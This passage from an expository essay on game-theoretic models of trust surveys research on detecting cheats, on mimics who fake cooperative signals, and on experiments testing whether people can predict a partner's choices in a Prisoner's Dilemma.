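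| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 40% and 60% | 60% | 50% | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 25% and 75% | 75% | 50% | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 10% and 90% | 90% | 50% | 1.80 |
| 0.01 | 1% and 99% | 99% | 50% | 1.98 |

Lowering c, the cost of looking, makes people more trustworthy, but the share of people who look stays at one half because Bill's choice between honesty and cheating doesn't depend on c. It depends only on how likely his partner is to be looking, and both options give him the same payoff when that chance is one half. If more than half of people looked, cheats would become rarer until looking was no longer worthwhile.

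In this model, a bigger temptation leads to more looking but no more cheating. If T rose from 3 to 5, three quarters of the population would have to look, and the trustworthy share at the rest point would still be 90%. A higher cost of looking has the opposite effect, increasing cheating without reducing looking.

If c is above 0.5, looking is never worthwhile and informed players die out. While more than half the population are trustworthy, everyone trusts everyone and cheats become more common. Once the trustworthy share falls below one half, nobody trusts anyone, except by mistake. Only cheats benefit from those mistakes, so trustworthiness slowly disappears.

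### Why the shares circle the rest point

A population that starts away from the rest point does not settle there. Güth and colleagues assume that each share grows in proportion to the advantage of the type it counts. When uninformed players trust everyone, this gives

dx/dt = h[y(T − P) − (T − R)]

dy/dt = k[(1 − x)(P − S) − c],

where h and k are the speeds at which trustworthiness and looking adjust. The table follows one cycle in the running example, with c at 0.1 and the two speeds equal.

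| Point in the cycle | Trustworthy, x | Looking, y | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 85% | 50% | Looking pays, so more people look |
| One quarter | 90% | 53.5% | Honesty pays, so trustworthiness spreads |
| Halfway | 95% | 50% | Looking no longer pays, so fewer people look |
| Three quarters | 90% | 46.5% | Cheating pays, so trustworthiness declines |

After the last stage the population is back where it started. x doesn't slow down as it approaches its resting value of 90%, because its growth depends only on y, and the growth of y depends only on x. When x reaches that value, y is at its highest or lowest, so x continues past it. Güth and colleagues show that the path is an ellipse and that one circuit takes 2π/√(hk(T − P)(P − S)). Faster adjustment of either trait shortens the cycle. They also prove that the cycling doesn't depend on growth being exactly proportional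 to advantage.

This depends on looking being a fixed trait. Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, describe what happens when people can choose whether to look. With c at 0.1, everyone looks when x is between 10% and 90%, and trustworthiness spreads. Above 90%, nobody looks and trustworthiness declines, so x settles at 90%. If x starts below 10%, nobody looks and trustworthiness dies out.

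This seems closer to how people behave in business, since a buyer can start checking references tomorrow. The cycles better fit habits of suspicion, which form slowly and outlast their usefulness.

Slow habits can help trustworthiness spread when it is rare. Güth and colleagues assume that a few new informed players keep arriving, so some people look even when fewer than 10% are trustworthy and looking loses them money. The few trustworthy people they find earn slightly more than cheats, and the trustworthy share slowly rises until looking covers its cost. Güth and colleagues conclude that "'nosiness' may not be such a bad thing altogether". However, people who trust strangers by mistake can cancel this effect. If uninformed players did so twice in a hundred encounters, about 2% of the population would have to be looking before trustworthiness could spread.

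### When looking gives the wrong answer

Güth and colleagues then allow for mistakes in what lookers see. Let a be the chance that a looker reads a trustworthy partner correctly, and let d, as before, be the chance that she finds out an untrustworthy one. Looking now pays when x is above

[c + (1 − d)(P − S)] / [a(R − P) + (1 − d)(P − S)]

and below

[d(P − S) − c] / [d(P − S) + (1 − a)(R − P)].

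The second expression is also the trustworthy share at the rest point, where the share of lookers is (T − R)/[d(T − P) − (1 − a)(R − P)]. If both kinds of reading are equally accurate and c is 0.1, the results are as follows.

| Accuracy | Looking pays when x is between | Trustworthy at the rest point | Looking at the rest point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 10% and 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 90% | 20% and 80% | 80% | 59% |
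| 75% | 35% and 65% | 65% | 80% |

When readings are less accurate, both looking and cheating increase, because each look catches fewer cheats and more looks are needed to keep them in check. The shares still circle the rest point.

Some cheats remain even when an unreliable test is free. With c at zero and accuracy at 90%, 90% of the population is trustworthy at the rest point. If the share were higher, a stranger who looked dishonest would probably be an honest person whom Rose had misread. She would do better to trust him anyway, so she would have no use for the test.

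At the other end, trustworthiness cannot spread in the running example if accuracy is two thirds or less, even if everyone looks. A cheat whom a looker accepts gains 2 over mutual defection, while an honest person whom she accepts gains only 1, so honest people have to be accepted more than twice as often as cheats to do better than them. This factor of two is the ratio (T − P)/(R − P) from Gauthier's condition, which Güth and colleagues derive in a different way.

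### When rare types are easier to spot

So far c has been the same whatever the mix of types. Güth, Kliemt and Napel (2009), in *Population-Dependent Costs of Detecting Trustworthiness*, doubt this. If a village has one cheat, people talk about him, and a newcomer hears his name within a day. The same goes for the one honest trader in a town of swindlers. When both types are common, gossip helps less, and finding out about a stranger may cost too much for honest people to gain an advantage.

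This lets a population get rid of its last cheats only if the cost falls at least as fast as the benefit of looking, which also shrinks to zero as cheats disappear. If c is 0.8 × x × (1 − x), it peaks at 0.2 when the types are equally common and falls to zero when either is absent. Looking is then worthwhile at every mixture in the running example, and people who look whenever it is worthwhile will drive out the cheats entirely. If there is also a fixed cost of 0.02, for the time it takes to ask at all, looking stops being worthwhile when about 92% of the population is trustworthy.

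### Who should pay for the looking?

Rose pays the whole of c when she looks, but other people benefit. By refusing cheats, she lowers what cheating earns, so there are fewer cheats and everyone else can trust strangers more safely. Other people can therefore leave the looking to her.

In the trust game, these free-riders are the uninformed players who trust everyone. The philosopher Peter Danielson, who turned Gauthier's dispositions into computer programs, drew attention to their counterparts in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An *unconditional cooperator* cooperates with everyone she meets and avoids the cost, c, of testing them. Among people who all cooperate, she gets 2, while a conditional cooperator who tests others gets only 2 − c.

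But an unconditional cooperator does better only while others keep defectors rare. Suppose everyone plays the simultaneous cap swap, looking is perfectly accurate and c is 0.1. All three types earn 1.8 in a population that is 50% conditional cooperators, 40% unconditional cooperators and 10% defectors. With more unconditional cooperators and fewer conditional ones, defectors would earn more than either. Without defectors, unconditional cooperators would gradually replace the conditional ones, and almost nobody could then recognise the first defector to arrive.

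People can reduce the problem by sharing the result of a single inquiry. If an inquiry into Bill costs 0.4 and everyone who deals with him pays for her own, 60% of players are trustworthy at the rest point of the trust game. If twenty people split the cost of one inquiry, each pays 0.02 and 98% are trustworthy.

Güth and Kliemt compare two ways of running such a service. eBay lets anyone read traders' records for free. The alternative, an imaginary platform called Big Brother, makes traders prove who they are and charges them a fee for information about one another. For each trader, it records the number of deals and successful deals, counted separately as a seller and as a buyer. It has no power to investigate, so it can only compare what the two parties report. If both report the same result, it records that result. If they disagree, it records a failure for both, unless one of them has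 reported against his own interest, in which case it assumes an honest mistake and leaves the records unchanged. Failing to report also counts against a trader.

In 1996 Kliemt and two colleagues simulated a platform of this kind. When more than half the traders were trustworthy and reported truthfully, good conduct replaced bad conduct. The researchers lacked the computing power to check whether the result would last.

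The free-riding remains, however, because someone has to write the reports, and a buyer who reports a bad seller spends her own time to protect strangers. Big Brother deals with this by penalising silence. eBay relied on its members' sense of community to get them to report, and Güth and Kliemt suspected that this sense would weaken as the site grew. They also noted that traders could register under new names, buy good reputations from other people or behave well in many small deals before cheating in a large one. They took careless trading on the internet as a sign that people thought cheats were too rare to be worth checking for. If so, their model predicts that fraud will increase.

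The economics of detection alone do not explain eBay's success in this comparison. Big Brother has better safeguards on paper, yet the authors doubt that it could have succeeded as eBay did. They suggest that eBay did well at first because it was less concerned with cheating and encouraged its members to cooperate. They call this speculation, but it fits one feature of their model, which is that a record-keeper can sustain trustworthiness only if there is enough of it at the start.

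### Inspections within a single relationship

In these models strangers meet once. When the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly, one can check the other often at first and less often later. *Mutual Reputation and Trust in a Repeated Sender–Receiver Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) analyses such a relationship, with tax audits among its applications. In each period, for example, a firm chooses whether to deceive an inspector, and the inspector chooses whether to trust the firm or pay to check. A check always reveals the truth. If it reveals deception, the relationship ends.

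Neither side knows whether the firm is the kind that never deceives or the inspector is the kind who always checks, except in its own case. Suppose the inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that the firm is the honest kind, and expects any other firm to deceive her half the time. One clean check raises her estimate to 67%, a second to 80% and a third to 89%. If she trusts the firm without checking, she learns nothing about what it did and her estimate stays the same, but the firm learns that she is not the kind who always checks.

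Lukyanov finds an equilibrium in which the inspector checks when her confidence in the firm is low enough, and the firm deceives her only when it thinks she is unlikely to be vigilant. Inspections therefore taper off as the firm builds a reputation for honesty. Relationships tend to end in clusters after bursts of checking, because checks expose deception. A higher inspection cost narrows the range of beliefs at which she checks, and a greater temptation to deceive widens it. A finite period of punishment can produce the same behaviour without ending the relationship.

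Frank's cooperators stop buying goggles when the population is honest enough, and Lukyanov's inspector stops checking when one firm seems honest enough. In both cases, successful scrutiny makes further scrutiny less worthwhile. But a firm that has behaved well for strategic reasons also benefits from the reduced scrutiny.

### How far detection goes

In *From Teleology to Evolution*, Berninghaus, Güth and Kliemt consider players who choose whether to be trustworthy and then, knowing how many others are trustworthy, whether to pay for information. Universal trustworthiness is not an equilibrium at any positive price. If everyone were trustworthy, nobody would pay, so a player who chose to be untrustworthy would go undetected and do better than the rest. Universal untrustworthiness is an equilibrium, because nobody pays to look for trustworthy players when there are none.

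The incentive to get better at detection also shrinks as c falls. Suppose Rose could read people perfectly without spending anything, while everyone else still spends c to look. At the rest point she would gain exactly c each time she moved first, which is 0.1 when c is 0.1 but only 0.01 when c is 0.01. Each improvement that spreads through the population therefore makes the next one less valuable, while learning it may take as much effort as ever. At some point before looking becomes free, further improvement is no longer worth her time.

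Gauthier can accept most of this, since nearly everyone remains trustworthy when the cost of looking is moderate. A race to full transparency is much harder to defend, because cooperators gain from looking only while there are cheats to find. Such a race is also unnecessary for cooperation. In the trust game, as the cost of looking falls towards zero, the share of trustworthy people approaches 100%, even though half the population still trusts strangers they know nothing about.

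## From 1990: Defectors who pay to look like cooperators

The defectors in Frank's model don't try to hide. But a defector who knows which sign cooperators look for has a reason to display it. If he succeeds, Rose can inspect Bill carefully and still learn only that he has the sign.

### The secret handshake

Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in Evolutionary Games*, showed how a better outcome could start with only a few individuals, a step missing from Gauthier's argument. He imagined mutants who can send a signal at no cost and recognize others who send it. They treat people who don't signal as everyone else does, but among themselves they reach the outcome that is better for both.

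Suppose everyone in the cap swap is a defector, until a few people start drawing a small star beside their signatures. They post their caps to anyone who uses the star and to no one else. If one person in a hundred does this, star-users average 1.01 and the others average 1. Star-users have an advantage however few they are, because defectors who don't know about the star cannot exploit them.

The advantage lasts until a defector starts drawing stars too. When everyone else uses stars, he gets 3 while they get 2. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya (1999) show that such imitators bring back general defection, and then a new group arrives with a different handshake. In their working paper, cooperation occurs half the time on average as mutations become extremely rare. In the published version, they claim only that it occurs "a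 positive fraction of the time". In their simulations with more frequent mutations, cooperation could still last for long periods. It was most common when the payoff from mutual cooperation was much higher than from mutual defection and the gain from cheating was small, although in some cases a bigger gain from cheating led to more cooperation.

Biologists discuss a similar case, the "green beard". *Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) describes W. D. Hamilton's thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a visible trait and makes them cooperate with others who have it. Carriers of this gene can't have the trait without the tendency to cooperate, but if separate genes control the two, an individual can inherit the trait alone and exploit everyone who trusts it.

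A signal can still be useful while it is new. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, Abolhasani, Moghimi-Araghi and Salahshour (2026) let costly signals evolve together with people's responses to them, and conclude that the signals persist because they temporarily organise cooperation. To explain this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they had to include short-lived correlations, which arise when a signal is rare, when offspring inherit it or when similar individuals live close together.

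### What a disguise has to cost

A lasting mark has to be expensive for defectors to copy. Among cooperators who trust anyone with the mark, a mimic gets T − k, where k is the concealment cost. As a cooperator he would have got R. The mark therefore holds only if

k ≥ T − R,

provided that being open to inspection costs both types the same. In the running example k must be at least 1, so glowing reviews that cost Bill 0.5 are too cheap to keep him honest.

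With these payoffs, mimics don't lose their advantage as they become more common. A mimic gets 3 from a cooperator and 1 from another mimic, while a cooperator who trusts the mark gets 2 and 0. The mimic therefore gains 1 in either case and loses k by mimicking. At k = 0.5, mimics are always 0.5 ahead of cooperators who trust the mark, and eventually replace all of them.

Cooperators who can sometimes see through the disguise don't need it to be so expensive. If they expose a mimic with probability d, he averages T − d(T − P) − k, and the mark holds when

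k + d(T − P) ≥ T − R.

In the running example, this condition is k + 2d ≥ 1. If the disguise is free, d must be at least 1/2, the detection benchmark. If the disguise costs 0.5, exposing a quarter of mimics is enough.

Frank's blush is informative because people can't easily control it. But defectors who find an easier way to look honest earn more, so both evolution and practice tend to reduce k, the cost of disguise. Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, quote a similar warning from the economists Robson and Samuelson that the expressions which reveal our feelings are themselves products of evolution. A theory therefore can't simply assume that nobody can fake them.

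*Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* makes the stronger claim that attempts to explain transparency through evolved physical signs of behaviour "must fail". That seems too strong, since a sign can survive if faking it lowers a defector's payoff by at least T − R. But anyone who relies on such a sign has to explain why no way of faking it at a smaller loss has appeared.

### Plain defectors, mimics and cooperators

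A defector without a disguise saves k, so mimics compete with other defectors as well as with cooperators. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, study all three types. Their conditional cooperators identify a plain defector with probability p but never identify a mimic.

The number r sets how severe the dilemma is. It is both what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator and what a player loses by being exploited. If we add 1 to each payoff, T is 2 + r, R is 2, P is 1 and S is 1 − r. The running example uses r = 1.

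In a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, each pair of types has a simple contest.

| Contest | Result for any r | Running example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperators and plain defectors | Defectors win from any starting mix if p < r/(1 + r). At higher p short of 1, the starting mix decides. At p = 1, cooperators win. | The first threshold is p = 0.5 |
| Cooperators and mimics | Mimics win if k < r, and cooperators win if k > r | The threshold is k = 1 |
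| Mimics and plain defectors | Plain defectors win, because they don't pay k | The same |

The threshold for p is the detection benchmark, and the threshold for k is the mimicry condition. The three strategies can displace one another in a cycle. Cooperators displace plain defectors when detection is good and there are enough cooperators to start with. Mimics displace cooperators when the disguise takes little from their payoff. Plain defectors then displace mimics, because the disguise gains almost nothing when hardly any cooperators are left to fool.

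All three types can earn the same if k is below r and lies between (1 − p)r(1 + r) and p(1 + r). In the running example, k must be below 1 and between 2(1 − p) and 2p. If k is 0.5, the three types earn the same at the following shares, rounded to the nearest per cent.

| Chance of spotting a plain defector, p | Cooperators | Plain defectors | Mimics | Average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
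| 0.8 | 31% | 63% | 6% | 1.13 |
| 0.9 | 28% | 56% | 17% | 1.06 |
| 1 | 25% | 50% | 25% | 1.00 |

Better detection leaves fewer cooperators and more mimics at this rest point. The disguise adds 2 to a defector's payoff whenever he meets a cooperator who would otherwise have detected him, so if cooperators detect plain defectors more often, the disguise can be worthwhile with fewer cooperators. When p is 1, everyone averages 1, the same as if nobody cooperated.

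Szolnoki and Perc describe this mixture as an equilibrium in which the types coexist, but a population would not stay there. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) had already analysed the more general model that Szolnoki and Perc's comes from, and showed that no mixture is stable if the disguise works at a constant rate. If mimics do better than cooperators, the mimics spread through a cooperative population, plain defectors then replace them, and cooperation collapses.

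### The same types on a grid

This result changes when players interact only with their neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc placed between 160,000 and 36 million simulated players on a square grid, where each had four neighbours and tended to copy those who were earning more. Different parts of the grid could then be at different stages of the circle, so the three types could keep replacing one another indefinitely. With r = 0.3, p = 1 and k = 0.02, cooperators spread in waves into areas of plain defectors, plain defectors spread into areas of mimics, and mimics spread into areas of cooperators.

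With r = 0.3, only cooperators survived once k was above 0.401 and p was above 0.2664. In a well-mixed population, cooperators beat mimics as soon as k is above 0.3, so the grid helps mimics to survive. If k is 0.35, a lone mimic with four cooperating neighbours earns 4 × 1.95 = 7.8. Each neighbour gets 0.7 from him and 2 from each of three other cooperators, a total of 6.7. One of them sees him doing better and copies him. The disguise gains the two mimics nothing against each other, so they now earn 6.5 each, less than a cooperator with only one mimic neighbour. Mimics can therefore persist in small numbers without taking over.

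With r = 0.3 and p = 1, raising the cost of disguise, k, from a low level increased the share of mimics until plain defectors died out, and then reduced it. Szolnoki and Perc explain that plain defectors survive partly by displacing mimics. When a higher cost keeps mimics from spreading as far, plain defectors have fewer of them to displace and die out first, which leaves mimics without their main competitor.

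Better detection can help mimics for a similar reason. With k at 0.2, cooperators could not survive at low p. At somewhat higher p, they coexisted with plain defectors by forming clusters, and at still higher p mimics appeared. Raising p further reduced the number of plain defectors, but mimics replaced them and the share of cooperators hardly changed. When r was 0.7, some intermediate values of p let cooperators take over the whole grid, but higher values let mimics back in.

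These results depend on the strong assumption that practice never helps cooperators recognise a mimic, since p applies only to plain defectors. Szolnoki and Perc defend this by saying that if cooperators could expose mimics too, the concealment cost would always be a disadvantage. That would be true if the disguise never worked, but a disguise that works most of the time can still be worth its cost.

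### When people learn to recognise the disguise

McNally and Jackson let cooperators catch some mimics. In the version of their model that produces a lasting mixture, the disguise works less well as it becomes more common, because people who often meet mimics learn what to look for. The chance that the disguise works equals the share of the population who are not mimics.

With the running payoffs, if cooperators always recognise plain defectors and make up a share x of the population, they average 1 + x². Mimics average 1 + 2x² − k, where k is the cost of the disguise. The two averages are equal when x is the square root of k, so a disguise that costs 0.25 leaves half the population as cooperators, and one that costs 0.81 leaves 90%. If mimics become more common than this, cooperators catch more of them and the mimics' share falls again. Plain defectors can't invade because they earn only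 1.

Mimics persist here because a trick becomes less effective as people grow familiar with it. This limit doesn't apply to a trick that works equally well however often people have seen it. The mixture also needs cooperators to be good at spotting plain defectors, because otherwise defectors have little reason to disguise themselves. McNally and Jackson find that the mixture survives under fewer conditions when cooperators misjudge plain defectors more often.

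McNally and Jackson looked for signs of this pressure in 24 primate species. They scored each species on whether it forms coalitions, shares food and cares for the young of others, and compared the scores with published reports of deception. Species that cooperated in more of these ways had more reports of deception, after allowing for the relative size of the neocortex and the amount of research on each species. The reports were nearly all anecdotes, as they acknowledge. We also can't tell from their result whether cooperation led to deception or some third factor encourages both.

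### When detection and deception improve together

Heller and Mohlin let cooperators invest in protecting themselves, which the models so far have not. They treat skill at deceiving and skill at seeing through deception as a single ability, so both sides can invest in it. The lowest level of this ability is free, and each higher level costs more. When two people of different levels meet, the one with the higher level deceives the other with probability q. If she succeeds, she reads his preferences perfectly and can make him believe whatever she likes about what she will do. If she fails, or if they have the same level, each can see the other's preferences.

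A deceiver in this model knows whether her trick has worked. If it hasn't, she cooperates and still gets R. In a population of cooperators at the lowest level she therefore averages R + q(T − R) − k, where k is now the cost of her level. Cooperation is stable if

k/q ≥ T − R

at every level above the lowest. Heller and Mohlin call the smallest value of k/q the "effective cost of deception". Suppose the second level costs 0.3 and works a quarter of the time, while the third costs 0.6 and works three quarters of the time. The ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. The second level is not worth buying, but the third is, so cooperation is unstable in the running example.

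A deceiver who can fall back on honest dealing when someone sees through him is harder to deter than a mimic who then loses the deal. If a disguise fails half the time, the mimic gains nothing from it even when it is free, while the deceiver with a fallback gains whenever it costs less than 0.5.

When cooperation is stable, nobody invests in the ability to deceive others or catch deceivers, because the investment earns nothing if everyone cooperates. If deception requires so little investment that it breaks this state, the Prisoner's Dilemma has no stable state. Heller and Mohlin suggest that the population might then cycle forever between naive cooperation and a mixture of ability levels in which people often fail to cooperate, much as in Wiseman and Yilankaya's model.

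Stable cooperation also requires equals to read each other perfectly at no cost. When Heller and Mohlin let each player see the other's type only with some probability below 1, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable however costly deception was. This is because the players' preferences depend only on what the two of them do. A cooperator who can't always read her partner has to be willing to cooperate despite a small risk that he will cheat. But then she will also cooperate with someone she recognises as an occasional cheat, if he cheats rarely enough, and he will do better than she does.

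Gauthier's conditional cooperator could refuse to deal with the occasional cheat, because she responds to what kind of person he is. Heller and Mohlin study preferences of this kind in an extension of their model, where cooperators *can* invest in defence. Everyone may have the same higher level, as long as it costs less than the gain from cooperating (1 in the running example) and deceiving people at that level costs enough. Suppose the second level costs 0.3, the third costs 1.5, and a higher level always deceives a lower one. Deceiving cooperators at the lowest level then costs only 0.3. If they all move to the second level, a deceiver has to spend another 1.2 to gain 1, so nobody tries, and everyone nets 1.7.

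In this example the race stops because the next step costs too much. But if deception is costly enough, almost any other convention can be stable under the same rules. The model therefore explains how cooperation might last, but not why people would arrive at it.

Deceivers can persist in other games. In Hawk-Dove, a contest in which both players want to avoid a fight, Heller and Mohlin find stable populations where players at higher levels of ability exploit those at lower levels, but their greater ability reduces their payoffs by as much as they gain. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, they describe a case where players at the second level always beat those at the first but have 1 deducted from their payoffs. If 99% of players are at the second level, everyone averages −0.99. They would average 0 if everyone were at the first.

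Heller and Mohlin treat deceiving and detecting as a single ability to keep the mathematics manageable, but accept that they are probably different skills. If deceiving is easier to learn, equal effort on both sides would leave cooperators at a greater disadvantage.

### Liars and investigators

Recent models also produce cycles. *Network Topology Shapes AI Intervention Effectiveness on Deception* (Song, Sarkadi and Han, 2026) simulates deceivers, truth-tellers who trust everyone, and investigators who tell the truth but give up some of their payoff to check what others tell them. Payoffs measure how far one player gets ahead of the other. In the main case, deceivers beat truth-tellers by 0.1, investigators beat deceivers by 0.15, and truth-tellers beat investigators by 0.25 because they don't check. The three types keep replacing one another.

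Song and colleagues then made some players stick to one strategy permanently. On a square grid, making 13% of players permanent truth-tellers raised deceivers to about 85% of the rest, because deceivers then had a steady supply of victims. The unconditional cooperators Danielson described do similar harm. Making 29% of players permanent investigators instead raised truth-tellers to about 66% of the rest. In both cases, adding more permanent players weakened the effect. Song and colleagues think of the permanent players as AI agents deployed to reduce deception, although in the model they differ from others only in never changing strategy.

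Song and colleagues also report that the cycling continues when they add a penalty for exposed deceivers. But under their formula and values, raising the penalty setting from 0 to 0.8 *reduces* a deceiver's loss to an investigator from 0.15 to 0.03, so the result is weak evidence about what happens when deceivers lose more from exposure.

In *The Evolution of Lying in a Spatially-Explicit Prisoner's Dilemma Model* (2026), players who respond to a partner's apparent type can evolve to tell the truth or to lie. Populations that began with only cooperators became more truthful, while those that began with a random mixture ended up full of defectors who scored well by pretending to be cooperators.

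People can also lie about others. *Deception Undermines the Stability of Cooperation in Games of Indirect Reciprocity* (Számadó, Szalai and Scheuring, 2016) models a society where people use reputations learned through gossip to decide whom to help. When the model allows deceptive gossip, people no longer agree about who is good, and cooperation collapses.

All these results depend on which types the modeller includes. *Complete strategy spaces reveal hidden pathways to cooperation* (Song, Ogbo and colleagues, 2025) examined a game in which players exchange free messages before they act. Earlier work had often included only some of the eight possible deterministic strategies, and including all eight fundamentally changed how the population evolved. Szolnoki and Perc's three types leave out, for example, a cooperator who pays extra to see through disguises.

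### Where the argument from better detection fails

Gauthier expected cooperators to gain from a general improvement in detection because they would get better at both recognising one another and avoiding defectors. But mimics carry the same mark as cooperators, so cooperators who get better at reading it accept more mimics as well as recognising one another more often. When they read the mark perfectly and trust it completely, m and w are both 1, which fails Gauthier's condition that m be more than twice w even where almost everyone is a cooperator. This contradicts the premise that cooperators' improved ability to avoid exploitation offsets defectors' improved ability to exploit them.

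The argument holds again if cooperators get better at detecting the disguise, as long as its cost doesn't fall enough to cancel the improvement. Suppose a disguise costs 0.5 and cooperators expose a quarter of the people who use it, which is just enough to make mimicry unprofitable. If they learn to expose 40% while the cost of the disguise falls to 0.2, the two changes cancel exactly.

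## From 1993: Experiments on whether people can tell and whether they pay to look

Experimenters have studied two things the models don't specify: how well people read one another's dispositions, and how much they will pay for scrutiny. Most of the subjects were students playing for small sums. Strangers who talk before a game they know is coming usually predict each other's choices better than chance, but not well enough to make honesty advantageous in the running example unless they turn nearly everyone away. When one experiment charged people for checking on a partner, they checked about half as often but trusted just as much.

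### Predicting a partner's choice

In the first of these experiments, reported in *The Evolution of One-Shot Cooperation* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan had 99 people talk in groups of three for half an hour. The participants knew that they would then play a Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two people in their group. The payoffs were 3, 2, 1 and 0 dollars, the same numbers as in the cap swap. Players could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. Each player then predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were right more often than chance would explain.

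Brosig (2002) and Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt (2012) got similar results from ten-minute conversations in pairs. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016), in *We can see inside*, ran three more experiments and combined the results of all six.

The percentage of correct predictions is a poor measure of detection. If 66% of people cooperate, someone who always predicts cooperation will be right 66% of the time without having detected anyone. We need to know how often people would be right if their predictions had nothing to do with the partner. Suppose a share b of partners cooperate and people predict cooperation a share g of the time. By luck alone they would be right with probability

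bg + (1 − b)(1 − g).

In the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues, players who already knew each other predicted correctly 70% of the time, below the 74.5% expected by chance.

The researchers therefore used an odds ratio, which divides the odds of predicting cooperation for someone who cooperates by the odds of predicting it for someone who defects. If Rose predicts cooperation for 80% of cooperators (odds of 4 to 1) and for two thirds of defectors (odds of 2 to 1), her odds ratio is 2. A ratio of 1 means her predictions don't distinguish cooperators from defectors. The table also gives the detection benchmark for each experiment's payoffs.

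| Experiment | Players | Predictions | Conversation | Detection benchmark | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frank, Gilovich and Regan | 99 | 198 | Threes, 30 minutes | 0.50 | Above chance |
| Brosig | 143 | 394 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 0.50 | 2.58 |
| Reed, Zeglen and Schmidt | 158 | 158 | Pairs, 10 minutes | 0.50 | Above chance |
| Sparks and colleagues, first | 60 | 168 | Threes or fours, 25 minutes | 0.50 | 0.90 |
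| Sparks and colleagues, second | 84 | 167 | Threes, 30 minutes | 0.70 | 2.19 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third | 158 | 283 | Pairs or threes, 10 to 20 minutes | 0.70 | 4.00 |

Together the six experiments give an odds ratio of 2.19, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.34 to 3.57. The results differ by more than sampling error would explain, so the effect differs between experiments. The one clear failure came in the experiment with the largest groups, where players may have had too little time with each partner. The highest of the four ratios in the table came from an experiment that revealed players' choices afterwards, so players had more reason to worry about their reputations. Without that experiment, the combined ratio is 1.99.

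Knowing someone beforehand may help, but the evidence is limited. The few acquainted players in Brosig's study predicted each other perfectly, but acquainted players in the first experiment by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

### Promises and small talk

A defector who knows that a game is coming has a reason to promise cooperation. The combined figure leaves out players who openly said they would defect. Their partners believed them and were right in every known case, so including them would have raised the measured accuracy. The remaining cases mostly test whether people can tell sincere promises from false ones, which is closer to detecting lies than to judging character.

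Manson, Gervais and Kline (2013), in *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, gave players no chance to make promises about the game. They recruited 105 students for a study of small talk, had them chat in groups of three for ten minutes, and only then announced a Prisoner's Dilemma. The payoffs were 9, 6, 3 and 0 dollars, three times those of the cap swap. Players chose whether to cooperate with each of the other two, then guessed what the others had chosen, earning a dollar for each correct guess.

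Players cooperated in 136 of the 206 choices (66%). They guessed 109 of the choices correctly, when chance alone would have given about 108 and always guessing cooperation would have given 136. They also guessed how the other two players had treated each other, and again did no better than chance.

A surprise game could make detection easier or harder, because in the conversation beforehand defectors have no reason to hide their intentions, but their partners also have no reason to look for them. The contrast with the earlier experiments suggests that people learn more when they are thinking or talking about the game. But a surprise game doesn't always prevent detection. DeSteno and colleagues (2012) also used one, and Manson and colleagues report that people in that study predicted each other better after talking in person than after chatting online.

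Talking face to face isn't always an advantage either. Manson and colleagues showed videos of the conversations to other students. Those who watched without knowing that a game would follow guessed 228 of 409 choices correctly, against 210 expected by chance. This was the best result of any group in the study, but fell just short of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that people in a conversation may be too busy managing the impression they make to judge anyone else.

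DeSteno and colleagues had found that people who crossed their arms, leaned back, and touched their hands and faces more often were less generous. Manson and colleagues counted the same four gestures and found that they predicted neither what people did nor what others expected them to do. This is evidence against the idea that cooperators can be identified by sight, at least from these gestures.

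The students seem to have relied on poor evidence. About 87% of their guesses about how a partner had treated them matched how they had treated that partner. They guessed after choosing, so they may have been justifying what they had just done. When the researchers controlled for those choices, students were *more* likely to expect cooperation from people who scored higher on a measure of callousness and manipulation. Manson and colleagues take this as support for the view that such people are good at charming others.

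People can also appear to detect cooperators when they are only assuming that their partner will choose as they do. Suppose half of all players cooperate and, because some pairs get on well and others don't, partners make the same choice 70% of the time. If everyone makes this assumption, 70% of predictions will be right, against 50% by chance, without anyone noticing anything about their partner's character. This could explain some of the success in the earlier experiments.

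### From predictions to the detection benchmark

In the running example, defecting on a conditional cooperator is no longer worthwhile if she detects at least half of defectors. Published totals from the small-talk experiment imply that the students guessed defection about as often for cooperative choices (57 of 136, or 42%) as for uncooperative ones (30 of 70, or 43%). Their detection rate of 43% was fairly close to the required half, but a high detection rate isn't enough if cooperators are suspected too. Someone who suspected everyone would detect every defector and have nobody left to cooperate with.

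The benchmark assumes that conditional cooperators always recognise one another. If they sometimes turn each other away, honesty is advantageous in the running example only when people accept cooperators more than twice as often as defectors, as in Güth, Kliemt and Peleg's trust game.

With the combined odds ratio of 2.19, judges who detect half of defectors will also wrongly suspect about 31% of cooperators. Among conditional cooperators who act on these judgements, cooperators are accepted 69% of the time and average a payoff of 1.69, while defectors are accepted half the time and average 2.00. So judges this accurate can meet the detection benchmark while defectors still earn more than cooperators.

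The same odds ratio corresponds to identifying cooperators and defectors correctly about 60% of the time each (confidence interval 54% to 65%). When accuracy is the same for both, honesty requires an accuracy of more than two thirds, which is above the top of the interval.

Judges could make up for poor accuracy by being more suspicious, but those with an odds ratio of 2.19 would have to turn away more than 92% of defectors, and would then turn away more than 84% of cooperators too. Cooperators would do slightly better than defectors, but would average less than 1.16, compared with 2 under perfect recognition. The players studied by Sparks and colleagues instead predicted cooperation too often.

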